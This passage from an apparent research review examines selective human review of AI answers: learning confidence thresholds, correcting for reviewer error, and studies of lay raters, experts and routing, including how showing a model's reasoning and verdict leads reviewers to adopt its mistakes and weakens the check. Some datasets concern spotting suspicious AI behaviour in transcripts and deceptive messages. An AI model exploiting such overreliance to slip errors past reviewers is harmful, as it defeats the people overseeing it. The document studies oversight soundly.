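$$n\left[\hat h \ln\frac{\hat h}{q} + (1-\hat h)\ln\frac{1-\hat h}{1-q}\right] \le \ln T + \ln\ln T$$

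where $T$ is the total number of rounds. The expression in brackets measures how surprising the observed accuracy would be if the true accuracy were $q$. With no verdicts, the estimate is zero, which favours routing. It rises towards the observed accuracy as verdicts arrive.

The table shows how many verdicts the formula requires before the system accepts a level, given 100,000 rounds, no queue, a cut-off of 75% and an observed accuracy equal to the true accuracy. The last column shows the extra cost compared with accepting the level from the start.

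| Accuracy at this score | Verdicts needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 49 | 12 |
| 95% | 97 | 19 |
| 90% | 193 | 29 |
| 79% | about 3,100 | about 126 |

The larger Qwen3 model's unanimous answers are the difficult case because their accuracy is so close to the cut-off. The system needs thousands of verdicts to establish that it should accept them, although each unnecessary review wastes only 0.04.

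The researchers measure the total cost of learning by regret, the expected cost of running the system minus the cost of the best possible policy, which knows every $h_j$ from the start. With $K$ confidence levels, the regret of KL-PBD is

$$O\!\left(\frac{K\log T}{\gamma}\right)\ \text{if accuracies are at least } \gamma \text{ from the cut-offs}, \qquad \tilde O\big(\sqrt{KT}\big)\ \text{in the worst case}$$

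In this formula, $\gamma$ is a gap in accuracy, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. In the first case, regret grows very slowly with the number of questions. In the worst case, regret roughly triples when the number of questions grows tenfold, so the average regret per question still falls towards zero. The researchers also proved that no method can do much better in general.

The table gives the regret on MedMCQA after 100,000 questions. A wrong answer adds 1 to the loss, so a regret of 40 equals the loss from 40 wrong answers.

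| How the system estimates accuracy | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic estimate, less cautious version (KL-PBD+) | 40 | 75 |
| Pessimistic estimate (KL-PBD) | 100 | 106 |
| Plain average of the verdicts | 2,237 | 2,443 |
| Raw score taken as the accuracy | 2,579 | 1,501 |

Trusting the raw score thus led to 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning method. MedMCQA suits learning especially well because accuracy barely varied with the score below 100%. The raw score was more informative on mathematics questions. For one small model whose score was nearly calibrated, trusting the score led to a regret of 102 after 100,000 questions, compared with 115 for KL-PBD+. After 200,000 questions, however, learning had the lower regret, at 138 compared with 204.

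The plain average failed in the same way as the system in the hypothetical case above. On the mathematics questions just mentioned, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs that differed only by chance. The runs that sent the fewest questions to reviewers tended to have the highest regret, because an early lucky streak had stopped their reviews.

Ignoring the queue also increased regret when the experts were slow. When they had only a 20% chance of finishing a question in each round, the queue was full in 41% to 56% of rounds under two methods that ignored it, and these methods had more than 200 times the regret of KL-PBD+. When the experts finished every question before the next arrived, accounting for the queue made no difference.

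These simulated experiments used the dataset's answer key in place of a human expert and drew questions at random from a fixed collection. The results therefore show how to learn from perfect verdicts under stable conditions, but real reviewers make mistakes and real traffic changes over time.

### Reviewer capacity and reviews for learning

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study the same problem for social media, where a harmful post can do damage while it waits for review. They argue that a fixed threshold wastes capacity because the number of posts and the number of reviewers on duty change over time. In busy periods, too many posts enter the queue and harmful ones stay up longer. In quiet periods, reviewers have spare time while the system misclassifies posts they could have checked.

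Their algorithm compares the expected harm of deciding a post automatically with the number of similar posts already waiting. It also sends some posts to reviewers mainly to collect labels. A rule based only on the current post undervalues a review, because the verdict will also improve later decisions about similar posts. The algorithm therefore puts posts of an uncertain type in a separate queue, which reviewers handle first. That queue holds only one post at a time so that these reviews don't crowd out ordinary ones.

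### How many verdicts a correction needs

Fitting a curve through all the scores takes far fewer labels than deciding about one score level near the cut-off. *BAS* (2026) found that isotonic regression came close to its best results with 50 to 100 labelled answers, but did much worse with 25 or fewer. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), which grouped similar decisions, temperature scaling needed 10 labels per group to cut the average calibration error by about a third, while Platt scaling needed 20 and isotonic regression 80. But temperature scaling soon stopped improving. With 320 labels per group, it left an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.078, against 0.046 for Platt scaling.

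These numbers are low because a curve combines evidence from neighbouring scores. This helps only if accuracy rises fairly steadily with the score, and on MedMCQA it hardly did. Further gains also require many more labels. Under Kotte's bound for isotonic regression, the remaining calibration error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of labels, so halving it takes eight times as many.

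A score can have a low ECE after correction and still rank answers poorly. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested models that answer questions about other models' internal activations. Correction gave a low ECE even to some confidence measures that had been higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

The labels also have to come from the questions that the system will face. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) set a separate threshold for each language in text-classification tasks and found that 100 to 200 labels per language were enough. But when the researchers took the labels from a dataset's official development set and tested on its official test set, a 90% guarantee held for only about 80% of Moroccan Arabic cases. When they split the same data at random instead, the guarantee held.

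### When the model or the questions change

Old verdicts can hide a change in accuracy. Suppose reviewers have checked 1,000 answers with the same score and found 90% of them right. The provider then updates the model, and accuracy at that score falls to 70%. After 100 more verdicts, the average across all 1,100 is still 88%, above a cut-off of 75%. An operator can give old verdicts less weight or drop them, but an estimate from fewer verdicts is noisier.

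KL-PBD has no protection against such a change, because it treats the accuracy at each level as fixed. Once it accepts a level at every queue length, it gets no more verdicts on that level, though continued random audits would supply them.

Operators can also check changes to the model more cheaply. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of items with known answers and rerunning it whenever the provider, model version or settings change. If agreement or calibration gets much worse, the operator pauses the system or returns to the previous version. A fixed set cannot detect changes in the questions users ask, so it does not replace audits of current answers.

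Refitting the correction curve may not be enough after a change. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares yearly recalibration with retraining the model on recent data, which it assumes is five times as expensive. Unlike recalibration, retraining can change the ranking of answers, which matters if the model now makes errors on the kinds of answers that used to be reliable.

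Retraining helped considerably at Pinterest. Gao and colleagues replayed six months of data and measured the share of low-quality posts that the system would miss if it passed the lowest-scoring half of all posts. A model that was never retrained missed 21.7% on average. Monthly retraining on a representative random sample reduced this to 17.7%. Retraining on a mixture of representative, borderline and recent posts, which the system kept close to the normal traffic, reduced it to 13.3%.

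Retraining a model only on its known errors can also do serious damage. In a test on the final month, a model retrained this way missed 72% of the low-quality posts, compared with 16% for one retrained on a random sample. Known errors come disproportionately from the posts that reviewers see, so they are not representative of all posts.

### When reviewers are wrong

Reviewers' mistakes enter the corrected score too. Suppose a reviewer approves a wrong answer with probability $a$ and a right answer with probability $b$. If the model's true accuracy is $h$, the share of answers the reviewer approves is

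$$\tilde h = a + (b-a)\,h$$

If the true accuracy is 70%, and a reviewer approves 30% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, the reviewer will approve 75.5% of all answers. With a cut-off of 75%, the system will then accept answers that it should send to a reviewer. Collecting more verdicts won't correct this error, and will make the operator more certain of the wrong figure.

A majority vote doesn't necessarily help. If three such reviewers judge each answer independently, the majority approves 76.0% of the answers, which is slightly further from the true share of correct answers than a single reviewer's approval rate. This happens because the vote nearly eliminates wrong rejections, which had partly offset the wrong approvals.

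Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, correct the bias by reversing the formula:

$$h = \frac{\tilde h - a}{b-a}$$

In the example, this gives (0.755 − 0.30) / 0.65, or 70%. The correction requires the reviewers' error rates, which an operator can measure on answers whose correctness is known. Hanada and Futami also show how to estimate the rates without such answers, from how often reviewers agree. Three reviewers are enough if each does better than chance, and two are enough if the operator can split the answers into high-scoring and low-scoring groups with different accuracies. In their experiments, correcting for reviewer error substantially improved calibration, whereas recalibrating to the uncorrected labels could make it worse.

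Estimating the rates from agreement works only if reviewers make mistakes independently of one another and equally often at every score. Both assumptions are doubtful when reviewers see the model's answer, because the same persuasive error can mislead all of them. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared how people labelled objects in images with and without a proposed label. Seeing the proposal made people more likely to choose that label in some image collections, but had little or no effect in KITTI, a collection of driving scenes. An operator can check for the same bias by having reviewers answer a small sample of questions without seeing the model's answers.

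On some questions, competent reviewers disagree because no single answer is clearly right. A majority vote discards this disagreement, so a score fitted to the vote becomes too confident about contested cases. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) found that fitting the score to one verdict per question, from a randomly chosen reviewer, worked almost as well as using the full range of opinions, with a difference in ECE of at most 0.006. An operator with such questions can therefore have reviewers judge more of them, once each.

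## Controlled tests of combined human and AI judgment

The third premise of selective review is that reviewers are more accurate than the model on the answers they receive. Three linked studies tested this by collecting answers to the same questions from a model and from people, then calculating how accurate different combinations would have been. Jain and colleagues found a clear gain from human review. Xu and colleagues found a gain too small to distinguish from zero, and Shi and colleagues found no consistent gain over the model or the people alone, whichever was more accurate.

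Rishub Jain helped lead all three studies, which share much of their method. The participants in each were paid members of the public recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Several people answered each question, and the "human answer" is their most common answer.

### Fact-checking with lay reviewers

Jain and colleagues took their 1,918 sentences from responses that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. They trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check the same sentences.

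The 475 human raters did their own online research and did not see the model's work. Prolific had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and their majority vote 80.6%, compared with 87.7% for the model. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the vote, which is still below the model.)

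However, the vote was right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences with a confidence score of 0.62 or less, while the model was right on only 60.5%. Review therefore adds 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 percentage points, by the gain formula. This gain is consistent with the combined accuracy of 89.3% that Jain and colleagues report.

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so the gain is probably somewhat larger than it would be on new ones. A range of other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the model. In a later round with more practised raters, the same threshold gave 90.3%, but this is only a partial check because the sentences and the model's answers had not changed.

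The largest gain came when raters could see the search results and quotations the model had collected, but not its verdict. Their vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and the combination reached 91.3%. Some of this improvement may come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In the later round, individual raters with no help were right 74.1% of the time, almost the same as the 75.1% for individuals who had seen the evidence.

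### Hours of review per corrected label

The published rating speeds give a rough estimate of the time each correction took. Unaided raters completed 25.2 ratings an hour. At 5.5 ratings per sentence, the 280 sentences needed 1,540 ratings, or about 61 hours. The vote corrected 30 more of the model's labels than it made wrong, so each net correction took about two hours.

The table repeats the estimate for raters who saw the evidence. They completed 14.8 ratings an hour, and each sentence received 6.4 ratings.

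| Who judges the 280 sentences | Accuracy | Net corrections | Estimated hours | Hours per net correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided raters, majority vote | 71.3% | 30 | 61 | 2.0 |
| One rater with evidence | 75.1% | 41 | 19 | 0.5 |
| Raters with evidence, majority vote | 84.5% | 67 | 122 | 1.8 |

Most of the reviewing time goes to repeated votes. One rater with evidence would make 41 net corrections in 19 hours. The additional votes would take another 103 hours and correct 26 more sentences. At $15 an hour, the rate Shi and colleagues paid, the first 41 corrections cost about $7 each and the next 26 about $59 each. An operator whose errors cost $20 each should therefore use only one rater.

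These figures are estimates, and the one for unaided raters is probably too low. It uses their speed on all 1,918 sentences, and doubtful sentences are likely to take longer. In ten experiments limited to doubtful sentences, raters averaged 14.2 ratings an hour, although most of them also had material from the model to read. At that speed, each net correction by unaided raters would take 3.6 hours. The estimate for the vote with evidence may be slightly high, because the researchers did not count all the votes they collected.

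### A wider range of questions

Xu and colleagues tested whether the result held for other tasks. They gave GPT-5-mini 1,586 questions from eight datasets, which covered web searches, long reading passages, reasoning puzzles, graduate-level science and other expert-level subjects. In three of the datasets, the model had to judge whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. They left a ninth dataset, of short factual questions, out of the routing test because the model answered 98.3% of it correctly.

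The model answered every question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. About 420 people answered the same questions. They could search the internet and consult AI tools, but could not rely on AI alone. The researchers used 40% of the questions to rescale the confidence scores and set the routing thresholds, then tested the rescaled scores and thresholds on the other 952.

On those 952 questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. The best combination was right 69.3% of the time, a gain of four questions over the model alone, with three from the web-search dataset and one from the science dataset.

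The study was too small to tell whether such a gain is real. Xu and colleagues estimate that the study had a 5.4% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points, hardly more than the 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gain. They had planned for about 1,500 questions, enough to detect an effect like the one in the fact-checking study, but only 952 were left for testing after they set the thresholds.

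The researchers picked out the questions in each dataset on which GPT-5-mini had the lowest confidence, and 122 of these were in the test set. Individual raters were right on 28.4% of them, compared with 37.7% for the model. A majority vote of the raters was right on 35.2%, so using it in place of the model's answers on all 122 questions would have given three fewer right answers.

People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Given the overall accuracies, the model must have been right and people wrong on about 28%. When only one of them was right, it was therefore the model about three times in four. The fitted routing rules accordingly kept the model's answer on 93% to 99% of questions.

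### Oversight tasks where people and models are nearly level

Shi and colleagues looked for tasks where people had more room to contribute. They collected 3,957 questions from eight datasets related to AI oversight, including a dataset only if a model scored below 70% on a sample. Some questions asked whether an assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Others tested cultural knowledge or asked which of two replies a user had preferred.

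The study had 416 raters, and three of them answered each question without help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered the same questions five times. Other groups of raters received suggestions from one of the models, and the routing tests included those raters' answers too. The researchers set thresholds on part of the data and tested them on 3,163 other questions, including two datasets held out entirely.

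Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the 3,957 questions and the unaided raters on 62.5%. Only the raters were right on 12.7% of questions, and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so a router that always chose the correct answer when either had it would have reached 78.0%.

The actual routers fell far short of the ideal. The researchers tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence signal, a way of rescaling it and a pairing of a model with a group of raters. For each configuration, they kept whichever of several routing policies did best on the test questions. Although this choice favoured the routers, they scored on average 0.3 points below the model or the raters alone, whichever was better.

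This comparison is demanding because an operator may not know in advance which source is better for a given task. On the cultural questions, for example, routing raised accuracy from 67.0% for Gemini alone to 70.0%, but this still counts as a loss because the raters alone reached 71.0%. Across all 3,163 test questions, the better policies combined with unaided raters beat either model alone by about 0.9 points.

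One of these policies chose the side whose answers agreed more with one another. With Gemini, it made 86 of the 418 available corrections, but its net gain was only about 28 answers, so it must also have replaced nearly 60 of Gemini's right answers with wrong ones. A second policy, which used a fitted threshold on Gemini's confidence, sent people only 54 questions and made 15 corrections. A third policy, which predicted whether each side was right, always chose Gemini.

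The ideal router's 78.0% also overstates what people can contribute. Some of their right answers are lucky guesses, so a high score for an ideal router is weak evidence of human skill. For example, Sonnet was right on 46.6% of the yes-or-no questions about deceptive messages. A coin flip would be right on half of the remaining 53.4%, so an ideal router choosing between Sonnet and the coin would reach 73.3% on average. With the real raters in place of the coin, it would reach only 61.5%.

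### Why fact-checking gained more

In Xu and colleagues' study, questions with low confidence scores were harder for the model. The table compares the model with the human vote on these questions and on the rest. I calculated the figures for the higher-confidence questions from the published totals.

| | Model right | Human vote right | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, 1,638 confident answers | 92.4% | 82.2% | 10 points |
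| Jain and colleagues, 280 doubtful answers | 60.5% | 71.3% | −11 points |
| Xu and colleagues, 830 confident answers | 73.5% | 52.0% | 21 points |
| Xu and colleagues, 122 doubtful answers | 37.7% | 35.2% | 3 points |

In both studies, the model's accuracy was more than 30 percentage points lower on doubtful answers than on confident ones. Human accuracy was also lower on the questions with doubtful answers, but by less, so the model's lead shrank by about 20 points. In fact-checking, the model went from 10 points ahead of humans to 11 points behind. On the broader set of questions, it stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 21 points to 3.

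This comparison suggests that the main obstacle in Xu and colleagues' study was the raters' low accuracy. A better score could have found some of the 8.9% of questions where people were right and the model wrong, but changing the threshold would not have made the raters more accurate on graduate-level science. On the suspicious-behaviour transcripts, though, the score ranked answers no better than chance. In one of those datasets, people were slightly more accurate than the model (83.3% against 81.7%), but the routers left every answer with the model.

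In Shi and colleagues' study, people and models performed about equally well overall, so routing could have worked if the scores had shown where people were better. They did so only on some tasks. Among questions where no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed and only one side was right, people were right on 33 cultural questions and Sonnet on 17. On reasoning puzzles that met the same conditions, people were right on 11 and Sonnet on 17.

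The household-robot questions had a different problem, because Sonnet was often confident when it was wrong. On 39 unsafe tasks, all of Sonnet's answers gave the same wrong verdict, while all three raters gave the right one. Because both sides were unanimous, the policy that compared agreement treated these tasks as ties and kept Sonnet's answer.

### The questions people can look up

In all three studies, much of the gain came from factual questions that people could check on the web. All the sentences in the first study were of this kind, as were three of the four questions gained in Xu and colleagues' study. Shi and colleagues' largest improvement over Sonnet was on web-search questions, from 81.2% to 86.2%.

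Unlike most tools, search can make up for a lay reviewer's lack of training, because the reviewer can find the answer on a reliable page. It works best when one page answers the whole question. Xu and colleagues examined 12 web-search questions that people got right and GPT-5-mini got wrong, and all 12 required only one fact. The model did better on questions that required linking several facts.

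Access to search doesn't give people a lasting advantage, because models can search too. Gemini 3 Flash, which had web search, was right on 89.2% of the web-search questions, and routing questions to the human raters added at most 0.4 percentage points. The raters were right 80.4% of the time, which was about level with Sonnet but well below Gemini. An operator who upgrades from Sonnet to Gemini could therefore lose nearly all the benefit of these reviewers, even if they work just as well as before.

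### Routing by type of answer

Shi and colleagues also found patterns in the disagreements that a confidence score would miss. In the robot tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused two that people accepted. People also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly accepted. If an operator had sent people every task that Sonnet accepted, people would have corrected 48 of its answers and made 15 correct ones wrong. Since carrying out an unsafe task is usually worse than refusing a safe one, the benefit would be larger than the net gain of 33 correct answers suggests.

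The cultural questions showed a similar pattern. Each question listed several statements to mark true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one as true, people were right in 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When it marked exactly one as true, Sonnet was right in 133 and people in 20. Sending people only the answers with more than one "true" would have corrected a net 73 of the 1,227 questions, a gain of about six percentage points. The tested routers gained at most 1.5 points over Sonnet on these questions.

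The gains are likely to be smaller on new questions, because these rules were derived from the same data used to estimate their gains. The cultural rule also relies on a quirk of the dataset, in which 93% of the questions have exactly one true statement. An operator who knew this could include it in the model's instructions.

Such patterns can transfer poorly. In a direct test, Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini a written list of the human strengths that Xu and colleagues had observed, such as looking up facts and spotting everyday fraud, and had it decide who should answer each question. Across the eight datasets, this router averaged about one point below the model alone, a difference that could be due to chance. It gained about five points on deceptive messages but lost about seven on cultural questions. A rule based on the type of question therefore needs testing on the operator's own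 work before use.

### How the results fit earlier research

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of human-AI combinations in 2024 that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the findings using Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Effect of combining ($g$) |
|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 |
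| With the better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| With the better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| With the better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

Combinations of people and AI usually performed better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened results when the AI was better.

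In all three routing studies, the model was more accurate than people overall. When that is true, combining human and AI judgment is usually less accurate than using the model alone. Jain and colleagues avoided this loss because their confidence score identified cases on which people were more accurate, which Xu and colleagues' score did not do.

The meta-analysis cannot predict the result for a particular system, because almost all of the variation between its results (97.7%) reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Most of the AI systems were also classifiers older than today's leading language models. But designers of a router can check whether people are more accurate than the model on the cases sent to them, which is the condition that mattered most in the meta-analysis.

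### How much better reviewers could do

In the fact-checking study, the accuracy of individual unaided lay raters on the 280 doubtful sentences rose from 67.3% in the second round to 74.1% in the third, probably because many had practised on similar tasks. Offering a bonus of an hour's pay for accuracy of at least 80% raised accuracy only from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

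Practice also reduced the need for a vote. The combined system was right 89.7% of the time with one practised rater per sentence and 90.3% with a majority vote, while the model alone was right 87.7% of the time. Having several raters matters more when they are less skilled. On Shi and colleagues' cultural questions, individuals were right 60.2% of the time and groups of three 71.0%. An operator who uses one reviewer per answer therefore cannot count on the accuracy that a study reports for a vote.

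None of the three studies used experts as reviewers. Xu and colleagues note that experts might change the results, especially in graduate-level science, where their lay raters' vote was right on 44.3% of questions and GPT-5-mini was right on 68.2%. Other research suggests that experts have a large advantage over models in some fields and none in others.

Experts have the largest advantage over models in executive decisions. *EuroExec* (2026) tested six frontier models on 413 complex questions in four domains of European business. Experts solved more than 90% of the questions and the best models about 50%, even though a question could count as solved if the answer met only 60% of a checklist. With this 40-point gap, sending a random fifth of the questions to experts would raise accuracy by eight points, and using a useful confidence score to choose which questions to send would raise it further.

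Accuracy would probably be highest if experts this far ahead answered every question themselves. Selective review would then save their time but lower accuracy, and the operator would have to decide how many more errors to accept in exchange. The test also measured how well experts answer questions on their own, and they may be worse at correcting a model's polished answer.

Experts judged research pitches much less accurately than AI models did in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026). The study compared 48 senior experts with two small fine-tuned models on 89 pitches in management. The experts' majority vote was right on 41.6% of the pitches, and the models were right on 62.9%.

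| 89 research pitches | Experts right | Experts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models right | 24 | 32 |
| Models wrong | 13 | 20 |

An ideal router would have reached 77.5%, nearly the same as in Shi and colleagues' study with lay raters. But among 45 disagreements of this kind, it would have to identify the 13 pitches on which only the experts were right. Sending all 45 to the experts would lose 19 more correct answers than it would gain.

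Experts also added nothing in a forecasting contest about new ventures. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) combined the forecasts of the best human expert with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The combined ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual outcomes, no better than the model's own ranking, and no other pairing of a person with a model did better. The study pooled two forecasts for every venture. A router that used the expert only for selected ventures might have done better, but it would have needed a way to select them.

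*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an older example from medicine, a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A doctor reviewing randomly selected GPT-4 answers would therefore be more likely to introduce an error than to correct one, unless reviewing them made the doctor more accurate.

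None of these four comparisons involved sending a model's doubtful answers to experts, so they do not test selective review directly. They show, however, that a professional title is a poor guide to who will be right. An operator can test the third premise by having the intended reviewers judge a few hundred low-scoring answers whose correctness is already known. The 280 sentences in the fact-checking study were enough to establish an advantage of 11 points. A sample of 122, as in Xu and colleagues' study, can rule out a large advantage but is too small to establish whether there is a difference of two or three points.

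## What reviewers are shown and how it changes their judgment

Most of the people in those tests answered without seeing the model's answer. Deployed systems usually show it, because correcting a draft is quicker than starting from nothing. But a reviewer who has read the answer is no longer an independent check on it, because they can adopt the model's mistake.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, gather several reasons for this from earlier research. People who see a system's decision before forming their own are more likely to agree with it, which is called anchoring. People also tend to accept automated suggestions, even wrong ones. Those who get repeated approval requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. With long use, they may also lose the skills they need to check the system's work. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described it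 as an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

Agreeing also saves effort. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, a rater who approved every doubtful verdict unread would have been right 60.5% of the time. Raters in the second round who did their own research were right 67.3% of the time. Their research gained them less than seven percentage points, so a tired reviewer would be tempted to skip it.

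People can rely too much on AI even when the question is easy. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people sorted patterns by their proportions of dark and light cells. They made almost no mistakes on most patterns, with or without AI help. But on the one type where a biased AI gave wrong advice, people with the AI made more errors than people without it.

### Accuracy when the model is right and when it is wrong

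A reviewer's average accuracy hides this problem, so it helps to split it in two. Let $a_R$ be the reviewer's accuracy on the answers the model got right and $a_W$ the accuracy on those it got wrong. If the model's accuracy on the routed answers is $a_M$, the reviewer's overall accuracy is

$$a_H = a_M\,a_R + (1-a_M)\,a_W$$

Seeing the model's answer tends to raise $a_R$ and lower $a_W$. Suppose the model is right on 60 of 100 routed answers:

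| Reviewer is right on | Without the model's answer | With the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 answers the model got right | 42 (70%) | 54 (90%) |
| The 40 answers the model got wrong | 24 (60%) | 14 (35%) |
| All 100 | 66 | 68 |

Average accuracy rises by two points, but the reviewer now corrects 14 of the model's errors instead of 24. If missing a wrong answer does more harm than overturning a right one, the operator is worse off.

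The average gain also depends on how often the model is right on the routed answers. In this example, showing reviewers the model's answer raises their accuracy by 20 points where the model is right and lowers it by 25 where it is wrong, so it helps on average only if the model is right on more than 25/45, or 56%, of the routed answers. A better confidence score routes fewer correct answers to reviewers, so it can make the display harmful. If the model were right on only 40 of 100 routed answers, reviewers would get 64 right without seeing its answers and 57 with them.

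### Nine displays for fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues ran the most detailed test of what to show reviewers. Their fact-checking model produces search results, a list of quotations it selected as evidence, its reasoning about each claim, a verdict and a confidence score. They built eight displays from these parts. A ninth, called debate, showed two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Each display went to a separate group of about 72 people, and another group worked without help.

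The table covers the 280 doubtful sentences. Jain and colleagues report the percentages, except the 45%, which follows from the other two figures in its row. The last two columns apply these percentages to the model's 111 errors and 169 right answers.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
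| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 68 | 49 |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 71 | 35 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 50 | 24 |

Showing raters evidence without a verdict improved their accuracy when the model was right and did not reduce it when the model was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict led raters to follow the model whether it was right or wrong. Their average accuracy was still slightly higher than that of raters with no help, so an operator who measured only the average would not notice that raters were following the model's errors.

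Showing a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused overreliance. Raters who saw only the verdict were less accurate on the model's errors too, but the drop could be due to chance, so it isn't clear that showing only the verdict is safe. Search results alone (68.7% accuracy overall) and the debate (64.9%) made little difference. The debate may have had little effect because it gave raters twice as much text as any other display and the model wasn't trained to argue both sides.

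Raters who saw a confidence score still followed the verdict, even though the score was low on every one of these sentences.

The harm from verdicts is better established than the benefit from evidence. The drop in accuracy on the model's errors when reviewers saw its reasoning and verdict would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The overall gain from evidence would arise by chance in about one in 43. But the researchers compared nine displays with the group that had no help, and if none of the displays had any effect, at least one would still reach that level in roughly a fifth of such studies. Jain and colleagues support the result by citing an earlier fact-checking study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, in which retrieved passages also avoided overreliance.

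Evidence collected by a model can help a rater even when the model has reached the wrong conclusion, probably because the model sometimes finds the right page and then misreads it. The quotations in this system were copied word for word from the websites, so a rater could read them correctly even if the model had misread them.

Raters in this experiment spent longer on each sentence with any of the displays than with none, so haste doesn't explain their overreliance. They evidently read the model's reasoning and found it persuasive.

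Overreliance also distorts the score when an operator corrects it using reviewers' verdicts. The model was right on 60.5% of the doubtful sentences. An operator who estimated this accuracy from how often raters agreed with the model would have arrived at about 58% if the raters worked unaided, 62% if they saw the evidence, and 74% if they saw the model's reasoning and verdict. With the last estimate, a system that accepts answers with an estimated accuracy above 70% would have stopped sending these sentences to reviewers.

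### Practice, pay and warnings

By the third round, when raters had more practice, evidence no longer made a measurable difference. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The combined system was right 90.5% of the time with evidence, 88.9% with the fullest display and 90.3% without help.

This makes sense if practised raters can find the useful pages themselves, because the model's searches then help them less and its mistakes can do them more harm. However, people could take part in more than one experiment in that round, so the groups were less separate than before. An operator who chose a display by testing it on new reviewers should test it again after a few months.

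Paying raters for accuracy did not eliminate overreliance on the model. Jain and colleagues' bonus hardly changed the average accuracy of unaided raters, but it raised their accuracy on the sentences the model got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, a barely statistically significant gain. Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus. Earlier research by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher rewards reduce overreliance, so the effect of pay probably depends on the task.

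Warnings also have a limited effect. One experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) had about 200 participants. Of those who were warned, 93% noticed errors in the AI's advice, compared with 81.6% of the others. But among those who noticed errors, the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong (24.4% and 20.5%, a difference that could be due to chance). Reviewers who know that a system makes mistakes also still have to work out which answers are wrong. The DeepMind displays included several warnings that the information could be misleading, but raters still followed the wrong verdicts.

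### Candidate answers and subtasks

Showing reviewers several possible answers instead of a single verdict might prompt them to compare the answers. Shi and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Raters saw up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale but no confidence score. In a second display, Gemini 3 Flash divided each question into subtasks, filled in those on which its repeated answers agreed, and left the rest to the rater.

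The table compares the majority vote of three raters with and without each kind of help. The ideal router's accuracy with help and the raters' accuracy when the model was right are calculated from the published figures.

| Help | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall | Ideal router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with Sonnet) | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% | 78% |
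| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% | 72% |
| None (compared with Gemini) | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% | 77% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% | 71% |

The subtasks raised average accuracy by two points but lowered the highest accuracy the combined system could reach by about five. Raters' judgments had become more like the model's, so consulting them could add less.

On the candidate display, raters often passed over the right answer when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right. In these cases, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time on questions about deceptive messages and 16% on questions about which reply a user had preferred. Picking one of the three candidates at random would have done better. The raters could not see Sonnet's ranking, so they weren't simply deferring to it. Whatever led Sonnet to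 rank the wrong answer first, or the rationale it wrote for that answer, probably made it attractive to the raters too.

The subtasks failed for a simpler reason. People were supposed to complete the ones Gemini left blank, but on the cultural questions Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank, so people were mostly reading completed subtasks.

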